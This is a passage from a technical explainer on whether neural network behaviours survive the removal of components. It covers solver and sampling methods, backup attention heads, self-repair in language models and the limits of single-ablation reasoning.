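Without monotonicity, any breaking set the search finds is still genuine, but the search can miss one. In the 18-neuron CLIQUE network, removing the inhibitors of Ana, Ben and Cleo changes the verdict from 0 to 1, but removing all four drivers as well leaves it at 0.

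### Asking a solver for a breaking set

General-purpose solvers can search for breaking sets without assuming monotonicity. Each candidate component gets a variable r that is 1 if the component is missing and 0 if it is present. One constraint limits the sum of these variables to at most k, others describe the network's arithmetic, and another requires the output to change. Further constraints can keep a path open. Any solution is a breaking set, and proving that no solution exists proves k-robustness.

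Consider the earlier example in which neuron A outputs 1, neuron B computes max(0, 1 − A), and the verdict is 1 if A + B is positive. With its removal variable, A contributes 1 − r_A. B's total is then r_A, so B contributes some amount b that equals r_A if B is present and 0 if it is missing. Four linear constraints express this:

- b ≥ 0
- b ≤ r_A
- b ≤ 1 − r_B
- b ≥ r_A − r_B

The verdict changes only if (1 − r_A) + b is 0 or less, which requires r_A = 1 and b = 0. If only one neuron may be missing, r_A = 1 forces r_B = 0 and therefore b = 1, so there is no solution. If two may be missing, the solver finds r_A = r_B = 1.

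A mixed-integer solver handles linear constraints like these, in which some variables must be whole numbers. A SAT solver, which looks for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, can also handle them once the arithmetic is written in bits. *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (2020) uses a similar encoding to score the importance of neurons. Each neuron has a variable between 0 and 1 that can lower its output and must be the same for every data point. If the variable can only be 0 or 1, the score becomes a choice between removing the neuron and keeping it.

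A solver saves time by discarding many removals at once. Suppose it keeps Cleo's inhibitor in the 18-neuron network. Cleo's switch then stays off, and so do the three acquaintance neurons that depend on it. At most one acquaintance neuron can still turn on, so the output neuron's total can't rise above −1. This rules out the 455 of the 560 triples that leave the inhibitor in place. But nobody can tell in advance how long the solver will take on a particular network.

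A ReLU neuron is "unstable" if the solver's bounds don't determine whether it is on or off, and the usual encoding gives each unstable neuron an additional 0/1 variable. *SART* (2026) presents an encoding that needs fewer than one such variable per unstable neuron on average. This encoding halves the number of these variables in the final layer, but the paper also includes a proof that no comparable reduction is possible in the intermediate layers unless P = NP. When the input is fixed, only neurons that come after a candidate for removal can be unstable, and the choice of what to remove determines their states.

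The same encoding can let the input vary within a region. With 26 candidates and k = 3, removal variables combine the 2,951 separate verification queries into one larger query.

This works because the removal variables take only two values. The product of a 0/1 variable and a bounded quantity can be written with linear constraints, as in the example. If a network's weights may also take any value in an interval, the constraints multiply two continuous unknowns. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) proves that verification then becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks whose neurons output their input sums unchanged, and even when the intervals are very short. Theorists believe this problem is harder than anything in NP, so the usual mixed-integer encoding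 is no longer enough.

The closest tested system concerns faults in a network's stored weights and biases. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks whether an attacker who flips a few bits in memory can change a network's behaviour anywhere in a given input region. The program first computes bounds on the output that hold for every permitted flip. If the bounds are too loose to prove safety, it passes an exact encoding to a mixed-integer solver. On networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, the first stage was up to 30 times faster than computing bounds separately for each possible attack.

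The program proved that most of the ordinary networks in the test were safe from the attacks considered. But by default, the attacker can change only one parameter, by flipping up to four of its bits. This resembles k = 1, where exhaustive search is already feasible, so we can't tell from the experiments how well the approach would work for larger removals.

### Testing random removals

Random sampling requires no assumptions about the network. If 299 removals drawn at random all leave the output unchanged, a researcher can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the possible removals are breaking sets. If the true share were 1% or more, the chance of drawing 299 harmless removals would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the size of the network.

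But k-robustness requires the share of breaking subsets to be zero. In the 18-neuron network, only one of the 560 triples breaks the behaviour when removed. A researcher who tests 299 random triples has a 59% chance of missing it, and would then correctly conclude that breaking triples are rare, although the network is not 3-robust. Finding the breaking triple with 95% probability takes nearly 1,700 random draws, about three times the number of triples.

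Sampling works better for monotone behaviours with very small breaking sets, because removing any larger set that contains one also changes the output. Suppose a researcher draws random sets of five from GPT-2 small's 144 heads. If one head is a breaking set by itself, 3.5% of the draws include it, and 299 draws will almost certainly find it. If the smallest breaking set is one particular pair, only about 0.1% of the draws include both heads, and the chance of finding the pair in 299 draws falls to 25%.

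Randomized methods don't avoid the hardness results either. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues rule out three kinds of fast probabilistic method for many of their circuit problems: those that are wrong on only a few inputs, those that are right with high probability on every input, and those that are always right but only usually fast. The conclusion about 299 draws is still possible because it concerns how common breaking sets are, which is an easier question than whether one exists.

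For accidental damage, it may be enough to ask the easier question of whether a network survives typical failures. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (2019), El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues start from the observation that a brain can lose a few neurons without any visible loss of function. They prove a bound on the output error when a small random subset of an artificial network's neurons fails, assuming that neighbouring neurons in a layer behave similarly. Such a bound can hold for typical failures even if losing some rare combination of neurons would be disastrous, and an interpretability researcher may be looking for that combination.

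### Bounds calculated from the weights

Some hardware gives every artificial neuron its own physical circuit, so neurons can fail individually. In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) calculate, without testing any failures, how many a network can tolerate. They assume that no neuron's output exceeds some maximum, such as 1.

The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer, whose output is a weighted sum. If the largest weight has size w, removing k neurons changes the output by at most k × w. With w = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.5, the network survives the removal of any five neurons. This calculation doesn't require running the network, and it holds for every possible input. Checking all inputs can still be hard in general, because when k × w exceeds the tolerance, the formula can't determine whether a particular network survives.

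In deeper networks, an error in one neuron can spread to every neuron in the next layer. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui multiply the possible error at each later layer by three numbers: the layer's width, its largest incoming weight, and the steepest slope of the function that turns a neuron's total into its output. For one neuron removed from the first layer, the bound is

change in output ≤ w_out × (N₂ × w₂ × K) × (N₃ × w₃ × K) × …

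Here N is a layer's width, w its largest incoming weight, K the steepest slope, and w_out the largest weight into the output.

In a network with layers of 100 neurons, weights of at most 0.1 and a slope of at most ¼, as for the common S-shaped sigmoid function, each later layer multiplies the possible error by 2.5. The bound is 0.625 with three layers and about 9.8 with six. The six-layer bound is nearly useless because the output is a sum of 100 terms of at most 0.1 each, so it can never exceed 10.

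El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that their bounds are tight, meaning that no smaller bound would be safe for all networks with the same widths, slopes and largest weights. A particular network may be far more robust than its bound guarantees. In the 18-neuron network, the verdict changes only if the output neuron's total rises by more than 2. Removing one inhibitor does not raise this total, but the same multiplication, with a slope of 1, gives a bound of 4 × 4 = 16 because it treats every neuron as connected to every neuron in the next layer.

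Following the real connections gives a better result. Ana belongs to two acquainted pairs, so removing her inhibitor can raise the total by at most 2, which isn't enough to change the verdict. Cleo belongs to three, so removing hers could raise the total by up to 3 as far as this calculation can show, and the result is inconclusive. Proving that this removal is also harmless would require accounting for the acquaintance neurons' biases, which keep those neurons off when only one person's switch is on.

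Bounds of this kind can also cover replacement values other than zero. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui consider faulty neurons that send arbitrary numbers. No network can tolerate even one such neuron if the numbers have no limit, but when there is a limit, a similar formula applies, with the limit as an extra factor.

### From breaking sets to the smallest circuit

Breaking sets can also help to find small sufficient circuits. Hadad and colleagues prove a duality between the two for monotone behaviours. A smallest set that includes at least one component from every breaking set is a smallest sufficient circuit, and the same holds if breaking sets and sufficient circuits are swapped.

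In the VERTEX COVER network, for example, the minimal breaking sets among the person neurons are {Ana, Cleo}, {Ben, Cleo} and {Ana, Ben, Dan}. No single person belongs to all three sets, but exactly four pairs have at least one member in each set: Ana and Ben, Ana and Cleo, Ben and Cleo, and Cleo and Dan. These are the four acquainted pairs, and each is enough to keep the verdict at 1.

Hadad and colleagues use the duality in an algorithm that tests the removal of every single component, then every pair, then every triple, skipping any set that contains a breaking set already found. After each round, a solver computes the smallest set that shares a component with every breaking set found so far. The size of this set is a lower bound on the size of any sufficient circuit, so if the set is itself sufficient, no smaller sufficient circuit exists.

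In the four-person example, the first round finds nothing. The second finds {Ana, Cleo} and {Ben, Cleo}, so Cleo alone is the first candidate, but keeping only Cleo doesn't hold the verdict at 1. The third finds {Ana, Ben, Dan}, and the solver then returns one of the acquainted pairs. By then the algorithm has tested only 11 removals (four people, six pairs and one triple).

The rounds are the same search that checks k-robustness by enumeration, so if the first three find no breaking set, the behaviour is 3-robust. Hadad and colleagues stopped at triples when they applied the method to a 34-neuron classifier of handwritten digits, which left up to 6,579 sets to test. They ran 14 tests in parallel with a limit of 30 seconds each, so testing every set could take almost four hours for one image.

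They compared it with two faster ways of finding circuits. The first is a greedy pass, like step 3 of the search tree, and needs one test per component. For a monotone behaviour, it ends with a circuit that fails if any combination of its members is removed, though a smaller circuit may exist elsewhere in the network. In some of the 50 runs, the greedy circuit was as small as the lower bound allowed. The second method, from Adolfi and colleagues, fixes an order of removal and uses binary search to find a point at which one more removal makes the circuit fail. It takes only about six tests for 34 neurons but tends to leave larger circuits.

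The component found by halving is a breaking point of the remaining circuit, but not necessarily a breaking set of the full network. In the OR network, removing A leaves a circuit that depends on B, but removing only B from the full network changes nothing because A is still there.

### What the verified circuits guarantee

Most of the experiments by Hadad and colleagues concern inputs or replacement values rather than which components to remove. In the first experiment, they looked for circuits that match the full network on three images of the same class when the rest of the network is set to zero. A circuit matched if its score for the correct class differed from the full network's by no more than a set tolerance. The usual approach tests only those three images, while the verified approach keeps a removal only if software proves that the match also holds for every nearby image. An image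 counts as nearby if no pixel value shifts by more than a limit, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.015 depending on the dataset.

A second experiment fixed the images and let the replacement values vary. The circuits found with zero or mean values often failed this test, while every circuit from the verified search passed. The table shows how often the circuits found by testing three images also held for all nearby images, and how long each kind of search took.

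| Images | Removable components | Tested circuits that hold for nearby images | Time to find a tested circuit | Time with proof for nearby images | Time with proof for replacement values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 19% | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28% | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Everyday objects and animals | 72 filters | 47% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes | 90 minutes |
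| Runways, for steering an aircraft | 8 filters | 10% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

The verified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 29.6 filters instead of 28.9 for traffic signs. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of circuits whose final check ran out of time. In the experiment with replacement values, that share reached 31% for the network with 72 filters.

The low percentages depend partly on how strict the test is. For the digits, when Hadad and colleagues required only that the correct class keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the tested circuits held for nearby images. In a larger neighbourhood, where each pixel value could shift by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the circuits found under the original test held, and the verified circuits grew from about 16 of the 34 neurons to 29.

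Proofs about nearby images cover many inputs but, like proofs about replacement values, they cover only one removal, that of everything outside the circuit. Neither kind of proof shows that the network is k-robust unless the behaviour is monotone. The traffic-sign circuits with proofs for replacement values kept about 34 of the 48 filters on average. If the behaviour were monotone, one such proof for a circuit of 34 filters would cover the removal of any of the 16,384 combinations of the other 14.

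The search for breaking sets of up to three neurons varies which neurons are removed and requires each result to hold for nearby images and a range of replacement values, so it comes closest to a check of k-robustness over a region. But the test is certain to be monotone only if the replacement values can be combined freely, and in the experiments all the values in a given test come from a single nearby image. The lower bounds on circuit size therefore depend on the assumption that the test is monotone, which could be false. No circuit in the experiments was smaller than its bound, which is reassuring but doesn't prove the assumption.

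Scale is a more immediate obstacle. The largest network had 72 removable components, half the number of attention heads in GPT-2 small. Hadad and colleagues note that verifying transformers remains a major challenge.

### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works on larger models and offers another kind of guarantee. Adding or replacing a few examples can change which circuit a discovery method finds. To address this, the paper's method runs the discovery method on 1,000 random subsamples of the examples and counts how often each component is selected. Components selected in nearly all the subsamples go into the circuit, and those rejected in nearly all of them stay out. Components with mixed results also stay out, but without a guarantee.

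In their main image experiments, the guarantee covers one added, deleted or replaced example. Each subsample omits any given example with probability 0.6, and a component needs a selection rate above 95%. Changing one example can affect only the 40% of subsamples that include it, so the selection rate stays above 55%, which is still a majority. Changing two examples could affect 64% of the subsamples and lower the rate to 31%. With larger datasets, the guarantee can cover up to 59 such changes. Because the selection rates are estimates, it holds with 99.9% confidence.

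The resulting circuits were often smaller and more accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best of them averaged 95% accuracy on the class they were meant to recognise, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits, and used about half as many components. In GPT-2 small, they completed sentences with the right name as accurately as ordinary circuits while using 58% fewer connections. Reusing intermediate results kept the computation for the 1,000 runs to about 2.4 times that of a single run.

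Stability of this kind is compatible with any level of robustness. In the OR network, a discovery method might select A and never B, whatever the dataset. A would then be correctly certified as stable, even though removing it would not change the verdict on input 1, because B can produce that verdict alone.

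## How much redundancy trained networks show

Researchers have often removed components from trained networks, but almost always in far fewer combinations than a k-robustness check requires. They usually remove one component at a time, or one chosen group, and report an average over many inputs.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Much of the evidence comes from the name-completion task mentioned earlier, in which "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave a book to" should continue with "Ann", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "Tom", and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers mainly measured how far the right name led the other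 name in logits, the raw scores that a language model turns into probabilities. The average lead was 3.56 logits, or odds of about 35 to 1.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers together by mean ablation, the lead fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over their role, and the team named the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Only four of these closely resembled the originals. One of the others seemed to copy the subject of the sentence, which is the wrong name.

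A circuit can reproduce a behaviour without containing everything the network could use for it. In the OR network, a circuit that relies on A fails once A is removed, although the full network still works. Wang and colleagues therefore devised a *completeness* test, which removes the same set of heads from the circuit and the full network and compares how well each still does the task. The circuit is complete if the two perform similarly whichever of its heads are removed.

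A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tested ten random subsets, each class of heads, and ten subsets that they built one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The random subsets and the classes produced small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the subsets built to maximize the gap, which usually mixed heads from several classes, produced gaps of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the intact model's lead.

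Completeness differs from robustness because it concerns whether removing the same heads harms the circuit and the network similarly. But each comparison includes the network's performance without those heads, which a robustness check also measures. As a robustness check, the experiment covered fewer than 30 of the 67 million subsets of heads and averaged the results over many sentences.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the three name movers again in 2026. On its sentences, the lead fell 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. To search for backups without knowing them in advance, the paper removed the three name movers together with each of the other 141 heads in turn, which covers 141 of the 17 million possible sets of four heads.

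### Parallel redundancy and compensation

A network can survive the loss of a component because another component was already doing the same work (parallel redundancy), or because a later component changes its output when the earlier one is removed (compensation). The OR network has parallel redundancy, since A and B each output 1 on input 1 whether or not the other is present. The earlier example where B computes max(0, x − A) shows compensation, since on the same input B outputs 0 while A is present and 1 when A is removed.

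Both networks give the same verdict after losing either neuron but not after losing both, so ablation alone cannot distinguish them. An experimenter can tell them apart by removing A while holding B at the output it had in the intact network. The verdict then stays the same in the OR network, where B is held at 1, but changes in the other network, where B is held at 0. Freezing later components prevents them from compensating for a removal but leaves parallel redundancy in place.

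*Conditional Co-Ablation* applied this test to the eight backup heads. These heads added 0.57 logits to the correct name's lead in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. Freezing the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the lead by about a further 0.6 logits. Part of their contribution was therefore present in the intact model, and the rest compensated for the missing name movers.

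The name "backup" also misleadingly suggests that these heads act only after a failure. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed them copying names in ordinary text with nothing removed. The heads also began to copy names when given the input that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same task, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that it is done. If that head were missing, the signal would be too, and a later head would do the task instead.

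### The Hydra effect and self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a larger model and on a different task. They used a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes its logits. An experimenter can therefore measure how much each layer adds directly to the predicted word's logit before and after removing another layer.

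When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often added more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which lowered the score of the predicted word in the intact model, lowered it less after the removal. For the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The experiment covered every attention and MLP layer, but only one at a time, so it corresponds to k = 1 with very large components.

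Compensation does not require dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that a network learns not to depend on any one of them. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout was the cause, but the Chinchilla model compensates even though DeepMind trained it without dropout. Dropout may still strengthen compensation. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training on the indirect-object task increased the compensation for one of the name movers, and suggests dropout as a possible reason.

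Rushing and Nanda tested single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of narrow tasks. They resample-ablated each head in Pythia-1B separately over a million tokens (words and word fragments), and ran similar tests on other model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 logits to the right word's score and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from word to word. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the right word's score.

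Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup components. Before computing logits, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. Suppose the right word has a logit of 10, the removed head supplied 0.5 of it, and the remaining 9.5 is scaled up by 2%. The new logit is 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this rescaling offsets 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. Rescaling does not explain the backup name movers, which kept about 80% of their increase in importance when *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the divisor fixed.

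Repair can also occur because a later component stops cancelling the output of the one removed. If one component adds x to a score and a later one then subtracts 0.7x, removing the first lowers the score by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons account for much of this effect, and that the neurons differ between prompts. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found similar cancellation in intact networks. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tends to cancel part of the previous layer's output, and cancels more when that output is larger. Removing a layer from such a model should also remove the next layer's correction of it, which would look like repair. But GPT-2 lacks this pattern between neighbouring layers and still has backup heads, so the pattern cannot fully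 explain repair.

### Removing groups of heads and neurons

The experiment closest to a k-robustness check concerns six neurons in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, recorded which neurons most influenced the next word on ten million prompts, then grouped those that repeatedly appeared together. The six neurons form one such group, which makes the model predict a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing these neurons changes the most likely next word after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

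Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts. They measured the change in KL divergence, which is 0 when the next-word probabilities stay the same and grows the more they change. Throughout the test they also ablated the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, except for four that are influential in many different texts.

| Neurons removed from the group | Average KL divergence |
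|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Shilov and colleagues treat a divergence of up to 0.2 as preserving the prediction. By that standard, the behaviour on average survives the removal of any one of the six neurons, even the one in layer 14, which can produce most of the behaviour alone. It does not survive the removal of every pair, so it is 1-robust but not 2-robust relative to the six neurons. Which neurons are removed can also matter more than how many, since removing three can disrupt the behaviour more than removing five.

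The search is complete, but it covers only six of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers. The result also describes a network from which the other neurons in those layers have already been removed, and it is an average over prompts on which the group had already passed tests of its importance. Shilov and colleagues call the pattern "redundant voting", which suggests parallel redundancy. Testing subsets cannot confirm this, because a neuron in layer 14 could respond to the loss of one in layer 5.

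Other groups in the same model lack this redundancy. Seven neurons help the model copy a name from earlier in the text, and removing just one of them raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Such small groups do not account for most of the model's behaviour. Groups of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, compared with about 3% for shuffled groups.

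Redundancy among attention heads also differs between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined models that read both images and text, and looked for heads that favour an answer from general knowledge when the image contradicts it. It found 21 such heads in Qwen-VL 7B. In 85.5% of the examples where removing all 21 changed the answer, removing any one of them alone left it unchanged. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

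For the surviving examples in Qwen-VL, the smallest set of heads whose removal breaks the behaviour contains between 2 and all 21 of the heads. Testing only single heads and the whole group cannot narrow this range. Removing individual leading heads still lowered the favoured answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits.

In a more extreme case, Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, studied small transformers that learned to reverse or sort sequences. Removing a group of early components together did 14 times as much damage as expected from removing each one alone, which had little effect. The study again compared removing single components with removing one whole group.

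When joint damage exceeds the sum of individual damages, the components can stand in for one another. The opposite pattern appears when a behaviour needs every component. If removing either of two components does all the damage, the individual damages add up to twice the joint damage. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which concerns a model of gene activity in cells, nevertheless uses "redundancy" for this second pattern, in which joint effects are smaller than the sum. The study removed every combination of features within eight groups of three and measured the effects on later features. Overlapping effects of this kind do not show that the model's output would survive any of these removals.

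If interactions between pairs of components predicted the effects of larger removals, researchers could avoid testing every subset. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) tested this on three groups of attention heads involved in choosing between two names. Removing the main group reduced the correct name's lead by only about 0.3 logits under mean ablation. The effect of removing it together with a second group differed from the sum of their separate effects by 1.83 logits. A model with all three pairwise interactions explained about 91% of the variation across unseen subsets, but a three-way interaction of 0.32 logits under mean ablation and 0.60 under zero ablation remained. A pairwise model can therefore predict well on average and still miss a set of components whose removal breaks the behaviour.

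### Larger models and sparser models

Larger networks don't necessarily compensate more for removed components, even though they have more components that could take over. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they removed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to take away roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then measured how far the name's lead fell, first with the rest of the network free to respond and then with selected heads frozen.

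| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in lead | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

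A negative number means that the lead grew after the removal. The three smallest models repaired all of the damage, while the largest repaired about a third. Much of the difference comes from "suppressors", heads that lower the score of a name the model already favours. Without the retrieval heads, the model favours that name less, so the suppressors subtract less. They normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so weaker suppression can offset more of the damage in the smallest model.

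The largest model still has active backups, since freezing them increases the drop from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. Gupta and colleagues also found that selected responses were spread over 34 heads in this model, compared with one head in the billion-parameter model. They suggest that some of the responses may cancel each other out, but have not tested this.

These results measure compensation for a fixed loss of heads, so they don't show that larger models have smaller breaking sets. Gupta and colleagues identified 98 retrieval heads in the smallest model and 389 in the largest. If many of those heads do the same work at once, the largest model could have more parallel redundancy while compensating less. Settling this would require searching for the fewest heads whose removal changes the answer. They instead ranked the heads and removed them from the top down, which tests only one growing sequence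 of sets per model. In a separate experiment, they tested six ways of removing half of all the heads.

The effect of model size looks different for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, for example by predicting B after A when "A B" appeared earlier. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that other components do not compensate for the loss of these heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads in several models, then a larger group containing them, and then only the other heads in that group. Removing the five had little effect in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, which showed the most compensation in the experiment. In four other models, the five heads mattered on their own. The evidence so far supports no general rule about size, because redundancy also depends on the task and the model family.

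Some researchers train networks to be sparse, with most weights fixed at zero, hoping to make their circuits easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Removing such a circuit from a sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

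This rules out one kind of redundancy, a complete second mechanism outside the circuit that works just as well. It also limits how robust the behaviour can be, because a circuit whose removal destroys a behaviour is a breaking set, and the smallest breaking set can be no larger than that circuit. But removing the whole circuit doesn't show whether the behaviour would survive the loss of one or two of the circuit's components. Sparse models may be less redundant than ordinary ones, but a direct comparison would have to remove small subsets of components from both.

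### A few chosen neurons can disable a model

Other researchers have looked for the smallest removal that destroys a model's general ability. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) ranked neurons by how strongly they reacted to noise in the input, then set the top-ranked ones to zero one after another. They stopped when perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen at least tenfold. In their tabulated results, this took between 3 and 28 neurons, even in models with tens of billions of parameters. Zeroing three neurons raised the perplexity of Google's Gemma-7B from about 10 to 6 × 10²¹.

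The collapse can be sudden. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France. With one neuron removed, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74. Removing a second lowered this to 0.46, though "Paris" was still the model's first choice, and removing a third lowered it to 0.000005. They interpret such jumps as collective effects, but removing neurons in a fixed order cannot establish this, because the third neuron might have the same effect alone. The three neurons together are a breaking set for this question, so the model is not 3-robust if they are all in H. The smallest breaking set could have one, two or three members.

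The number of neurons that must be removed to disable a model varies between models. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that removing five neurons disabled LLaVA-1.5-7b, a model for images and text, whichever of ten kinds of object the images showed. Disabling InstructBLIP, another model of this type, with the same approach required removing at least 1,200. Such numbers also depend on the search method. Some models have "super weights", single weights that are critical to everything they do. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms them in the OLMo models, but reports that zeroing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B did no harm. Size is therefore a poor guide to which weights are critical, and those two models may still have critical weights elsewhere.

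These results are consistent with the evidence of backup heads because the candidate sets differ. A name-completion behaviour can survive the removal of any one attention head and still rely on a neuron that every behaviour depends on. When H includes such neurons, almost every behaviour has a very small breaking set.

They also don't conflict with the common finding that networks tolerate random damage. Suppose a network has a million neurons and its output changes only if three particular ones are all missing. Even removing a random tenth of the neurons would remove all three only about once in a thousand attempts. The network would tolerate almost any random damage of this kind, but it is not 3-robust.

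Shilov and colleagues removed either six chosen neurons or six random ones from Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Removing the random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged, while removing the chosen ones gave a median KL divergence of 4.99.

How much redundancy a network shows also depends on which behaviour the experimenter measures. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads in three models after identifying them as redundant using a language-modelling benchmark. Performance on the benchmark stayed the same or improved, but the models reproduced 44% to 94% less of the text they had memorised.

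## What follows when removing a component changes nothing

Most ablation experiments remove one component at a time, and researchers usually set aside the components whose removal has no effect. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Removing the component left the behaviour unchanged.
2. If the component had contributed to the behaviour, removing it would have changed the behaviour.
3. So the component does not contribute.

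The argument is valid, but step 2 is false whenever another component can produce the behaviour instead. In the OR network on input 1, A and B each send the output neuron a signal that is enough by itself, while C's signal has weight 0. Removing any one of the three leaves the output at 1, so by this argument, none of them contributes. But removing A and B together changes the output.

The same thing happens in any network that is 1-robust relative to H. Removing any one member of H leaves the output unchanged, so every member appears unimportant, even if removing two particular members together would break the behaviour.

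A null result shows that the network doesn't need the component for that input when everything else is in place. Showing that the component never matters takes far more work, because the experimenter must compare the output with and without it for every combination of the other candidates that could be removed. With 26 candidates, that means about 34 million comparisons for each component.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a similarly strict standard for small pieces of a model's weights. Every subset that includes the important pieces must reproduce the output, whereas a weaker test removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces together and checks once. In the XOR network, labelling every node except v₁ unimportant passes the weaker test but fails the stricter one, because adding v₂ back to v₁ changes the output. Even the stricter test doesn't determine which of several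 interchangeable components is important. In the OR network, labelling A as the only important neuron passes, and so does labelling B as the only one.

### The "but for" test

The conditional in step 2 is a version of the "but for" test used in philosophy and law, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces the idea to David Hume and David Lewis and argues that interpretability researchers rely on it while ignoring its known failures.

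In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw and also without Billy's, so by the test neither throw broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a variant called pre-emption, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives. Her throw clearly broke the bottle, but Billy's rock would have broken it if she hadn't thrown.

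Overdetermination corresponds to the parallel redundancy of the OR network. Pre-emption corresponds to compensation, as in the earlier network where B computes max(0, x − A) and switches on only when A is missing. Mueller writes that single ablations in such a case would find A and miss only its backup. That is true when the backup is imperfect, but here B replaces A completely, so single ablations miss both. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) makes the same point about pre-emption in general.

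Lewis tried to widen the test by counting as a cause anything linked to the effect through a chain of dependences. Mueller repeats a well-known objection, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, so the widened test counts the boulder as a cause of the survival, even though the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

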